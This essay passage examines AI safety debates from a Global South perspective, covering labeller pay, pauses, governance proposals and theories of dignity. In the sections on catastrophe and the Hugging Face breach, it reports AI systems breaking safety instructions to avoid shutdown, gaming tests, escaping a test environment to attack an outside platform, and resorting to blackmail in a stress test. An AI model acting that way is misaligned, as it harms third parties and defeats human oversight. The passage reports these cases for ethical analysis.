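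In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and benefit, because one side may still take an unfair share. By this standard, comparing Kamau's pay at Sama with his old wage shows that he gained from the job, but not that Sama's terms were fair. Defenders of outsourcing can reply that if labellers demand more, the work will go to another country. That is a serious worry in an industry with hundreds of suppliers, but it is a weak excuse for the pay under OpenAI's contract, since raising it would have cost so little.

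The objection also assumes that workers knew what they were agreeing to. Mutemi (2025), a lawyer for Facebook moderators, writes in *African workers are taking on Meta and the world should pay attention* that her clients expected call-centre and translation work. No court has ruled on this, but if it is true, their taking the job is weak evidence that they accepted its dangers. The OpenAI labellers received a bonus for explicit content, so they probably had some warning, though few people could predict how months of reading it would affect them.

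Comparing monthly wages also leaves out harm that continues after the job ends. One former moderator told allAfrica that most of the group were getting worse and had no mental health care. A moderator who becomes too ill to hold another job may have been better off working as a guard.

The main grounds for calling the OpenAI contract exploitative are therefore low pay and inadequate care. The contract also comes close to being extractive, since the lasting value went to OpenAI and the workers had few decent alternatives. It is harder to establish from four interviews whether they could realistically have refused.

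### What users contribute

OpenAI trained its classifier partly on customers' prompts, so people who use a model can help make it safer, often without realising. Amitabh Kant, India's former G20 negotiator, complained at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that American companies improve their models with the Global South's data and will sell the results back at a very high price.

Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026) reports Amitabh Kant as saying that India supplies nearly 33% of the data companies use to refine their models. But Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that India gives ChatGPT "33 per cent more data than the US", and The Statesman's *Amitabh Kant urges Global South including India to build indigenous AI models* has almost the same wording. These are very different claims, and both could be true only if the United States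 supplied about a quarter of the data. Neither Outlook Business nor Business Today gives a source for the number.

Other evidence makes even the quoted version doubtful. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's chief executive as saying that India has 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, second to the United States. With fewer users, India could supply a third more data only if each Indian user contributed considerably more than each American. That is possible, but companies don't train on every conversation, so user numbers are a poor guide to how much data a country supplies. India probably contributes a lot, but the evidence is too weak to put a percentage on it.

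Users get something back immediately, often for free, so this exchange is less one-sided than Kant suggests. The paid service supports his argument better. At the same summit, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said Kenyans were among the largest users of ChatGPT subscriptions, which cost around $20 a month. That is nearly 9% of what Grace earned before tax. Thigo asked for prices that reflect conditions in the Global South.

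Withholding data could also leave a country's own people less safe, because a filter trained on few examples of a language will probably work badly in it. A better arrangement would give speakers more control over how companies collect and use their language. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an essay that makes a similar case and calls for investment in the communities that produce and digitise language.

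### Costs of safety and costs of the industry

Critics often list these burdens together, but only some of them come from making models safe.

| Burden | Main cause | Likely effect of weaker model safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling abusive text for a chatbot's filter | Safety work, though the filter also helps to sell the product | Less exposure and fewer jobs, but more abusive output |
| Moderating Facebook posts | Social media | None |
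| Labelling footage from smart glasses | Product development | None |
| Training on users' conversations | Mostly product improvement, partly safety | Little change |
| Minerals, water and power for data centres | The AI industry as such | No reduction, and perhaps faster building |

The smart-glasses work shows how easily safety work and product work get confused. HapaKenya's *Oversight Lab petitions ODPC to probe Ray-Ban Meta glasses for privacy violations* (2026) reports that Kenyan workers at Sama had to view bathroom visits, bank card details and pornography filmed through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan digital rights group, asked the data protection authority to investigate. Kamau confirms that the project handled such material but thinks the press exaggerated. Either way, the workers were helping Meta improve a consumer product, and repealing a law against dangerous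 AI would not change their job.

Even the text-labelling contract had a commercial purpose. GPT-3 was hard to sell because it sometimes produced violent and racist remarks, so OpenAI had good reason to build a filter even if no government asked for one. The export controls and staged releases that critics call containment don't depend on this labour. OpenAI defended the work as a "necessary step" towards safer tools, and the filter may well have been necessary, but that doesn't justify the pay or the working conditions.

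Weakening safety rules would be a poor way to help the labellers. When Sama cancelled its contract with OpenAI, they stopped reading descriptions of abuse but lost income, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT with a filter nine months later. If developers dropped filters, users, including those in Kenya, would see more of the material that labellers now read.

A case against Facebook's owner, Meta, suggests the harm poor filtering can do. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a claim that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. One petitioner's father, the chemistry professor Meareg Amare, was a Tigrayan whom Facebook users called a "snake". Gunmen followed him home and killed him in November 2021, three weeks after the first post against him. The court has not decided whether Meta was responsible, and a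 social media feed is different from a chatbot. But moderators in Nairobi handled much of Facebook's African content at the time, so Ethiopians had their own reasons to want them to have enough time and support to do the job well.

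## The safety advocates' case: shared catastrophe and risk imposed without consent

Ethiopians had good reason to want Facebook's moderation to work, even though they had no part in designing it. Safety advocates similarly argue that people with weak defences gain the most from preventing a disaster caused by frontier models, even if somebody else prevents it.

Much of the best work on this side comes from authors from the Global South. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi. In a 2023 paper, he, Malonza and Adan asked how much influence poorer countries have over catastrophic AI risk. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues asked what those countries stand to lose. In *The Essential Convergence* (July 2026), the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group proposed an international compact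 on the worst dangers.

Safety advocates combine two independent arguments, one about interests and one about rights. The shared-catastrophe argument is that an AI disaster would hit poor countries hardest, so those countries should want strict prevention. The imposed-risk argument is that developers have no right to endanger people without their consent.

### An interest in prevention

The shared-catastrophe argument has four premises:

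1. Advanced AI could cause severe harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts beyond human control.
2. That harm would cross borders, so a country can't avoid it by staying out of the race.
3. It would do the most damage where defences are weakest, which usually means in poorer countries.
4. Those countries can't protect themselves well enough once a dangerous system is in use.

If all four hold, stopping a dangerous system at its source benefits the Global South at least as much as it benefits the countries where its developers work.

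The evidence for the first premise is strongest on cyberattacks. The United Nations scientific panel describes a model that found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The makers of the Firefox browser used advanced models to fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The best new models could reproduce 83.1% of the 1,507 known weaknesses in one test, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Repairs like Firefox's make users safer, but an attacker could use the same ability to exploit flaws before they are fixed.

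Evidence about biological weapons and loss of control is less direct. Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the scientific report of the same name, reports that 23% of high-performing AI tools for biology have potential for misuse, though a tool with that potential is still far from being a weapon. On control, the UN panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so good results are less reassuring than they used to be. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that science can't currently rule out catastrophic harm as AI becomes more capable.

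The second premise has a precedent from before frontier models. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to about 150 countries, using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret. It disrupted hospitals in Britain and Jakarta. Indonesians had no say in whether the agency built the tool or how it guarded it. The compact's drafters generalise from dangers like this to the claim that one country's regulatory failure could affect everyone, as ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) and ICT4Peace's later account of the launch explain.

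A specific case is more useful for the third premise than the UN panel's general claim about Southern vulnerability, which has little evidence behind it. In 2022 criminals attacked more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies with ransomware, and the government declared a national emergency. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) puts the cost at about 2.4% of the country's annual output. The same share of American output that year would have been more than $600 billion. The attackers didn't need a frontier model, so the case shows how fragile a small state can be, but not how much AI would add to the risk.

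Poverty doesn't always make a country more exposed, though. A clinic that keeps its records on paper has less to lose from a cyberattack. Official death rates from COVID-19 were lower in Africa than in Europe, partly because Africans are younger and partly because many deaths went unrecorded. The countries most at risk may be those in the middle, which have moved their payments and public services online but have few people who can defend these systems. Kenya, where much of the economy runs on mobile money, fits this description better than Chad.

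The fourth premise comes from Abungu and colleagues' 2024 paper. If a government blocks a foreign model, its citizens can still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides their location. The government could try to slow the model down at the data centre, but it may not know which one to target, and the data centre may be in another country. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. These limits support prevention at the source for anything that reaches users over the internet. They matter less for hospital software or police cameras, which a government buys and can refuse.

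### Six harms, and what safety rules could do about them

The 2024 paper covers much more than accidents. It concerns "highly capable AI", meaning systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which its authors expected within five to ten years. It lists six ways such systems could hurt the Global South, which it defines as excluding China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore.

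Companies in rich countries could automate the office and factory work that they now send abroad, and poor countries would lose the advantage of cheap labour. Foreign governments could supply AI weapons to warring factions, as several have reportedly supplied drones in Sudan. Dictators could replace soldiers and censors with machines that never refuse an order out of conscience. AI systems could manipulate people who trust technology heavily, and they could spread Western values at the expense of local ones. A system with the wrong goals could cause mass death.

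Safety rules would help with some of these risks much more than others. Testing and guarding models could make weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control less likely. But a perfectly safe model could still put a call centre in Accra out of business, perhaps sooner, because companies prefer to automate with software they can rely on. Abungu and colleagues also note that AI would suit an autocrat only if he could control it. Research that makes models more obedient could therefore help him, unless developers refuse to serve him.

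Safety work may be part of the cultural problem. Developers train models to behave acceptably partly by having people rate the models' answers, and those ratings reflect the raters' values. The paper cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than its predecessor, a change the researchers attributed to this training. A Nigerian Muslim or Pentecostal might reasonably see that as a drawback of making the model "safe".

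The manipulation argument is the weakest of the six. It relies on surveys that found people in developing countries trust AI more, and on the idea that less schooling makes people easier to fool. One study behind the idea about schooling measured belief in scientific misinformation, which isn't the same as susceptibility to a persuasive chatbot.

The shared-catastrophe argument therefore gives poor countries a good reason to want strict testing, but only for some of the harms that threaten them. Slowing AI as a whole would delay all six harms, along with the benefits.

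The premise about weak defences applies only to disasters that people can survive and recover from, such as an epidemic, a banking collapse or a long power cut. If AI killed everyone, it would kill Norwegians and Malawians alike. Advocates who say that AI might cause human extinction and also that it would hit the South hardest are usually talking about two different events.

### Risk imposed without consent

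Abungu and colleagues call mass death in the Global South "particularly unjust" if the technology that caused it was developed in the North and mainly benefited people there. Safety advocates who make the imposed-risk argument start from that thought. They hold that it is wrong to expose people to serious danger unless those people agree to it or could reasonably accept the justification. A few companies and governments are exposing everyone, though most people can't opt out and most of the profit goes elsewhere. These advocates conclude that unrestrained development wrongs those people and should be restrained.

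This argument reverses the colonial charge. Most people would say the colonial wrong was France's testing of atomic bombs in Algeria, not the later treaties against such tests. By analogy, a company that runs a dangerous experiment on the whole world behaves more like a colonial power than a government that stops it does.

There is good evidence that few people control the danger. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN panel, so they make most of the decisions about safeguards and release. Government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that users and the general public are the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and that developers and the bodies that govern them bear the most responsibility for reducing those risks.

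The premise that imposing risk requires consent needs qualification, because nobody can live without endangering others a little. Every driver puts pedestrians at risk without asking them. If every risk required consent, a single objector could stop all traffic. Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) proposes a more workable rule: exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. In the case of traffic, pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, drivers carry insurance, and the same speed limits apply to everyone.

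Frontier AI doesn't do well by this standard. A teacher in Zambia benefits from access to Fable 5. But if an American laboratory's mistake shuts down her bank, no insurance scheme will compensate her, and she had no vote on the limits the laboratory observed. International law can hold a state responsible for harm that crosses its border. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for a smelter whose fumes had damaged farms in Washington State. But the tribunal could measure damage that had already happened, whereas the danger from a future model can only be estimated.

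"Domination" describes unrestrained development more accurately than "colonialism" does, and it applies to many people in rich countries too. Such development meets the no-say condition, since the people exposed can neither take part in the decision nor refuse its effects. It partly meets the condition about one-way value, because users everywhere gain something. It doesn't meet the unfitness condition, because developers don't claim that Zambians are incapable of judging the risk, and they expose people in Ohio to the same danger. However, a voter in Ohio can help choose the government that regulates the laboratory, and a voter in Zambia can't.

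### The breach of Hugging Face

Until 2026, discussions of imposed risk were mostly hypothetical. That July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing open AI models and data. ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach* reports that the agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and had broken out of their test environment. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

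Neither Hugging Face nor its users, who include developers in poor countries with no other affordable source of models, had agreed to take part in the test. The incident therefore supports the claim that developers endanger outsiders without asking, but not the claim about unequal harm, because the direct victim was a well-funded technology company that could detect the attack and publicise it. A ministry in Lusaka might have noticed a similar attack much later or not at all.

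This incident strengthens the argument for restraining developers, but not the argument for giving other countries less access. Withholding the models from foreigners would have made no difference, because the danger came from inside the developer's own testing programme and one of the models wasn't on sale anywhere. Rules for how a company tests its agents might have prevented the attack.

ITWeb also mentions an Anthropic study of 16 models in which some resorted to blackmail to complete a task. Unlike the Hugging Face breach, which one company's agents carried out against another company, the study was a stress test with no real victim, so it is evidence of how models might behave.

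### How likely is a catastrophe?

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The compact's drafters concede that loss of control is uncertain and the most debated of their four extreme risks. The other three are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and mass manipulation. Abungu and colleagues (2023) ask the reader to accept that a catastrophe is plausible and refer to other writers for the argument. A government with under-resourced clinics may reasonably want a stronger case before it spends money or gives something up.

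Advocates reply that waiting for proof is also risky, because governments that wait until they are sure may miss their chance to prevent the harm. The UN panel calls this the evidence dilemma. Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* explains the compact's reasoning in similar terms. Regulators usually learn from failures such as air crashes and banking crises, but some failures may not leave a second chance. This is true, but the same argument could be made about almost any imagined disaster, so it can't justify every precaution by itself.

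A safety measure is worth its cost if the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the loss a disaster would cause, exceeds that cost. Suppose stricter testing abroad lowered Costa Rica's yearly chance of another attack like the one in 2022 by one percentage point. If such an attack cost 2.4% of output, the benefit would be 0.024% of output a year, or about $17 million for an economy of $70 billion. That easily justifies asking developers to report serious incidents within about 72 hours, as the compact proposes according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*. It would not justify giving up AI for a decade unless the loss were much larger or the probability much higher, and experts dispute both figures.

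Concern about these dangers extends beyond the West. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* lists frameworks for frontier risk from China and the United Arab Emirates, guidance from India, and laws in Brazil and South Korea. The Strategic Foresight Group, however, describes Brazil and South Korea as still developing their laws. This agreement doesn't prove that the danger is real, because governments can share a mistaken fear, but it makes extreme risk harder to dismiss as a Californian preoccupation.

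### Would a pause freeze today's ranking?

If everyone paused AI development now, the current leaders would keep their lead. The UN panel estimates that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, with 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. During a pause, OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling their existing models with little fear that a newcomer would overtake them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly favoured countries that were already ahead, by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

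Whether a pause has this effect depends on what it forbids. Suppose the leading developer is two years ahead. If nobody may go beyond today's most capable model, the leader has to wait, and a follower who keeps working can catch up in two years. If instead nobody may train a more capable model than they already have, the gap remains. If only companies with a proven safety record can get licences, the incumbents will probably get them first.

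A limit on the frontier would therefore help followers catch up, provided they could get the chips. But combined with national caps like those in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the same limit would nearly freeze the ranking of countries. A pause of many years would add to the problem, because governments would have to track advanced chips to enforce it, which would give the countries that make the chips even more control over those that buy them.

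The objection also assumes that the ranking would change for the better without a pause, which is doubtful. Abungu and colleagues expect highly capable AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because rich countries have the infrastructure and skills to profit from it. India might catch up in an open race, but Malawi would probably fall further behind, and more quickly.

### The price of waiting

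Delay can kill people too. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. If frontier AI would lead to a complete cure, and a one-year pause would postpone it by a year, the pause would cause about 600,000 deaths. To save as many lives on average, it would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by 0.6 percentage points. If a year of extra safety work would remove a tenth of the danger, someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe should support the pause, while someone who puts the chance at 1% should oppose it.

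The example favours the critics of a pause, because it assumes that a discovery reaches patients at once. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed it waited years longer, largely because of the price. The UN panel found that AI in health care brought measurable benefits where clinics could already refer and treat patients. Where clinics can't do this, a village may lose less from a year's delay in frontier AI development than from waiting another year for a nurse.

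Many of the benefits also come from systems that a frontier pause wouldn't affect. Stopping work on larger general-purpose models wouldn't end India's eye screening, which is a narrow medical application, or AlphaFold, which more than three million researchers now use to predict protein structures. The main loss from a pause would be the discoveries that only a more capable general model could make, and there may be many of these, though nobody can count them in advance.

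Wiaterek and colleagues go further and deny that safety and development conflict. They argue that lasting innovation requires safety, because people don't adopt technology they distrust and investors avoid countries with unpredictable rules. They cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced electricity, and blame its failure on neglect of local risks. Their example of success is M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, which won customers through strong security and institutional backing.

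M-PESA supports Wiaterek and colleagues' argument less well than they suggest. Kenya's central bank let it start in 2007, before the country had a dedicated law on mobile payments, and wrote many of the rules as the service grew. That is a good argument for close supervision but a poor one for delaying a product. They are most persuasive about security that a country builds for itself, such as protecting the computers its hospitals depend on, but this doesn't show that a pause decided in California would also help Kenya develop.

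### What else "safety" can cover

Safety can be a cover for commercial and military aims, though these aims are often stated openly. When the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, the commerce secretary said that the review had strengthened American leadership in AI. GCSP reports that in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington and Beijing would agree a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Terrorists clearly qualify, but somebody still has to decide who else counts as a rogue actor. The Framework's third tier, which included Haiti, shows how broad such a category can become.

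Companies also have mixed motives. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, told other governments to listen carefully to what developers say about dangerous models. Developers know their products better than anyone, and a company that admits its product may be dangerous is usually speaking against its own interest. But such a warning can also advertise how powerful the product is and support rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

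A danger can be real even when those proposing rules against it have mixed motives, but such motives are a reason to check whom the rules restrict. A rule that restricts the country or company proposing it deserves more trust than one that burdens only others. By this measure, limits on how OpenAI tests its own agents seem more trustworthy than the June 2026 order, under which Americans regained access before foreigners did.

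### Who would set the pace?

Between July and September 2026, chief executives and heads of government joined campaigners in calling for AI to be slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

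Twelve days later, during the UN General Assembly, three civil-society groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On the same day, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, responded to world leaders' speeches at the UN. He welcomed their calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but wanted practical solutions to follow.

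Ramaphosa asked BRICS to set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that get stronger as models become more capable, and simultaneous investment in developing countries' own AI. Few of the other proposals give that investment as much weight.

Two more detailed plans come from think tanks. The Strategic Foresight Group's compact would have countries test the most capable models before release, using a threshold of about 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> training operations. It would not create a global regulator. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from Canada's CIGI, is stricter and would prohibit developing AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures exist.

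| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Companies that volunteer, at least at first | The companies, with outside evaluators watching |
| AI Safety Connect's statement | Developers that use AI to build better AI | Governments |
| Ramaphosa's BRICS mechanism | Developers in member countries, if governments make reporting mandatory | BRICS governments and the scientists they appoint |
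| Strategic Foresight Group's compact | Developers of models above the threshold, in countries that join | National authorities, using shared definitions |
| CIGI's convention | A core group of countries, and eventually all | Probably a council, under rules that the core group writes first |

For now, nearly all of these would restrain American and Chinese developers, because hardly anyone else trains such models. The Diffusion Framework, by contrast, would have put its strictest limits on outsiders. A Brazilian or Kenyan has little reason to call it colonial when Anthropic invites inspectors into its own offices. But the people who would be restrained are mostly the same people who decide on the restraints, and everyone else has to rely on their judgment.

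CIGI's plan raises the problem of latecomers most clearly. Its rules are meant to apply eventually to every country, so that none can impose unacceptable risks on the rest. That aim follows from the imposed-risk argument, but if a core group writes the protocol, a country that develops frontier AI in 2035 will have to obey rules it had no part in negotiating. The BRICS mechanism, by contrast, would give South Africa and Brazil a role from the start and would include China, whose companies build some of the leading models, but it couldn't compel an American company to admit inspectors.

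The two arguments support having some such rule but don't settle who should write it. Even with a perfect scientific estimate of the danger, people could reasonably disagree about how much to accept in return for faster medicine or growth. A country where malaria is common may accept more risk for a quicker cure than one with good hospitals and an ageing population. It may also accept less, because it would recover more slowly if things went wrong. A committee in Washington or San Francisco can't decide this for that country from test results.

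The imposed-risk argument is particularly awkward for the present rule-makers. If a company wrongs Zambians by exposing them to a 1% chance of disaster without asking them, a government that declares that risk acceptable without asking them wrongs them in much the same way. António Guterres warned in July that without common rules, governments and ordinary people will lose influence over where AI leads (UN News, 2026). He is right that without rules, developers decide. But a rule that two governments or six companies make among themselves only moves the decision from one small group to another. Maria Ressa, the UN panel's other co-chair, told UN News (2026) that no country can deal with AI alone and that the UN is the body that could, if its members are willing to act.

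Segun and colleagues see no contradiction in wanting both safety and control over how it is achieved. They accept that the risks of frontier AI are universal, and they also write that Africa has "every historical and policy reason" to focus on sovereignty. Africans share the danger, so they have reason to want rules. They also have reason to help write those rules, given their history of being ruled by outsiders who claimed to act for their good.

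A developer still doesn't have to consult Zambia before it shuts down agents that are attacking somebody else's computers. People may stop their own dangerous activity without anyone's permission, and a government may stop a company on its own territory. Other countries have a much stronger claim to a say when someone decides that the testing is safe enough to resume, or that those countries must accept limits as well.

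## Dignity: what treating countries and people as equals demands

Suppose that a safety rule made in Washington protects Zambians, places almost no burden on them, and implies no insult to their competence. A Zambian might still object that nobody asked her. Her complaint is about dignity, meaning the equal standing that entitles persons, and by extension peoples, to reasons for what others do to them and a say in it. Philosophers disagree about where this standing comes from and what violates it.

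### Four accounts of dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person has no equivalent. Kant based this worth on people's capacity for morality. On his account, a developer would offend dignity by reasoning that an accident in Malawi would be cheap because Malawians earn so little.

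Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, calls "dignity" a poor name for this worth. Kant's German word was *Würde*, which is closer to "worth", whereas dignity used to mean the rank of a bishop, a judge or a noble. Waldron argues that modern law keeps the idea of high rank but gives it to everyone. Value and rank call for different responses. A curator respects a vase's value by keeping it safe, but officials who kept a judge safe in a locked room and ignored her rulings would be denying her rank. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, similarly reads Kant as describing a status that people have more than a value they contain. A right to be given reasons and have a say follows more directly from rank than from worth.

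Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who later joined Algeria's war of independence, wrote about people whose rulers denied them this standing. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) he reworked Hegel's story of a master and a slave. Hegel's master wants the slave to recognise him, but Fanon thought the colonial master wanted only work. He also thought that even a generous gift can leave the recipient's standing unchanged. France had freed its slaves by decree, and he believed that freedom granted from above left the master's superiority intact. (This is unfair to Martinique, where slaves rebelled in May 1848 before news of the decree arrived.) *Fanon and Hegel on the Recognition of Humanity* finds in his work a right to demand human behaviour from others and a duty not to renounce one's own freedom.

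Metz (2011), in *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, bases dignity on people's capacity for community. *Ubuntu* means humanness in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and is commonly explained with the maxim that a person is a person through other persons. Metz divides community into identity, in which people think of themselves as "we" and pursue joint projects, and solidarity, in which they help one another for the other's sake. Because dignity depends on having this capacity rather than using it, scoundrels and prisoners in solitary confinement have dignity too. He presents this as a modern theory built from southern African ideas, not as a record of what any particular people believed.

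Oyowe objects in *Strange Bedfellows* that a theory based on communal harmony can't secure individual freedom. Metz replies that the one basic good in his theory is the capacity to commune, and that rights are ways of respecting it, so he isn't balancing freedom against community. This explains well why slavery is wrong, since slavery takes away a person's choice of whom to live with and how. It explains less well why we should respect the freedom of a hermit, or of a country that would rather have no part in the AI race.

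### A people and its government

The preamble of the United Nations Charter affirms the dignity of "the human person" and the equal rights of "nations large and small", and the Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Equality among people differs from equality among states, though diplomats often speak as if they were the same. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel encouraged this confusion in 1758, when he wrote that a small republic is as sovereign as a great kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. The analogy is misleading because a republic, unlike a person, can suffer hunger or humiliation only through its people.

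An idea that Waldron takes from Hannah Arendt better explains the equality of states. Arendt thought that citizens in ancient Athens treated one another as equals because it allowed them to have a political community, not because they believed nature had made them equal. Sovereign equality can be useful in the same way, since it lets Luxembourg and China sign a treaty on the same terms. It also matters to individuals, because a Zambian can't take her own complaint to a negotiation in Geneva and normally depends on her government to raise it.

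A government therefore holds its equal standing on behalf of its people. If negotiators ignore Zambia's elected foreign minister, they also slight the voters she represents.

### The kind master

A Roman slave with a gentle master might have lived comfortably and done more or less as he pleased. In an interview with Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit follows the Romans in calling such a slave unfree. The slave acts as he likes only because his master allows it, and the master can change his mind.

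Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defines domination as being exposed to someone's power to interfere in one's choices at will, or nearly so. Interference can mean removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person can be dominated even if no one interferes. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her say whatever she likes.

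Suppose an American company gives Ghana's health ministry free and unlimited use of its best model, and doctors come to depend on it. The company or the US government can end the arrangement at a day's notice for any reason, but neither ever does. The ministry still has to consider how Washington might react before it criticises American policy or orders Chinese servers, and a more generous gift would give it more to lose. Pettit would ask whether each side can look the other in the eye without good reason to fear its power or defer to it, and Ghana's officials probably can't.

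A promise to use the power only in a real emergency doesn't help much. Pettit calls a power arbitrary if it is unchecked, even when its use is justified. The US government might have an excellent reason every time it withdrew a model, but foreign users would still depend on its judgement alone. Many of them learned of this dependence only from the June 2026 order. On Pettit's account, people can be dominated without knowing it, though the powerful party must know what it is able to do. Ghana would be freer under a less generous contract with six months' notice and an independent arbitrator than with unlimited access that someone else could withdraw at will.

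Not every dependence on a supplier is this serious. Pettit reserves the strongest complaint for interference in "basic liberties", the choices that people need to flourish in their society. These vary with technology, and might include using a system that runs a country's hospitals, but not using an app that translates menus. A supplier also has little power over a customer who can switch to another within a week. Pettit doesn't demand complete protection either, because social pressure can be enough to restrain the powerful. American companies want foreign customers and would lose them by cutting people off carelessly, which restrains the companies more than it restrains their government.

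Pettit also assumes that the domination of a group matters because of how it affects the group's members. In the Ghanaian case, the doctors and patients who depend on the arrangement therefore matter more than the pride of the state.

Pettit's article replies to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person. Kolodny thinks this can happen only between individuals who deal with each other, and only if the difference in power shows in how they behave or feel. So a Ghanaian official can be the inferior of an American official who lectures him, but Ghana can't be America's inferior in this sense. Kolodny's theory explains condescension well but is less useful for revocable access, since American officials could stop being condescending and still have the power to switch off the model.

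### A guardian who is right and says nothing

An international board of excellent testers forbids Senegal to use a new medical model. The board gives no explanation and hears no appeal. Three years later, researchers find that the model would have recommended a fatal dose for one patient in a thousand, so the board was right and saved many lives.

Kant's passage about price doesn't count against the board, which treated nobody as replaceable. But in a 1793 essay he called paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable. Such a government treats its subjects as children who can't judge what is good for them, and the board fits that description, at least for this one decision.

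Waldron's account condemns it more directly. He argues that courts respect dignity by holding hearings, where people present their side and judges must answer their arguments. A person has a point of view, unlike "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". The board dealt with Senegal as a surveyor deals with the house. Waldron also quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who did not want to be ruled by "Platonic guardians", however wise, even though he knew that his own vote decided nothing.

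For Metz, the board shows solidarity without identity, like a person who helps a stranger anonymously. It does Senegal good but makes the country a subordinate instead of a partner in a joint project. Fanon would probably notice that the board wants nothing from the Senegalese, not even their agreement. Pettit would add that explanations alone aren't enough, because the board could explain every decision well and still not be accountable to anyone.

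Silence also does practical harm. Senegal's doctors can't tell whether the decision was careful or lazy, and they lose the chance to suggest a remedy, such as having a pharmacist check every dose. Sometimes the reason for a ban is dangerous to publish, for instance if it reveals how a model could help someone make a virus, and sometimes an emergency leaves no time to explain first. Neither difficulty justifies saying nothing for three years. In the first case, the board could show its evidence to a few Senegalese scientists in confidence. In the second, it could act immediately and explain a week later.

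### A neighbour who shares the profit

A chemist works in a garage on a crowded street. She believes her experiment has a 99% chance of producing a valuable drug and a 1% chance of destroying the street. She promises each of the 20 other households $50,000 from the profits but doesn't ask whether they agree to the experiment.

Each household's expected payment is $49,500, and some would gladly accept the deal. Kant's account rules out treating the money as equivalent to a child's life. Yet deep-sea fishermen accept danger for pay, and few people think they sell their dignity, because they decide for themselves. The chemist insults her neighbours by assuming their consent, not by promising them money.

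The chemist may interfere with her neighbours even if nothing explodes. Pettit counts it as interference to make an option more likely to have a consequence that matters to the person choosing it, and she has knowingly made it more dangerous for them to sleep at home. Pettit mainly has penalties in mind, so this stretches his definition a little, but it explains why the neighbours can complain before any accident.

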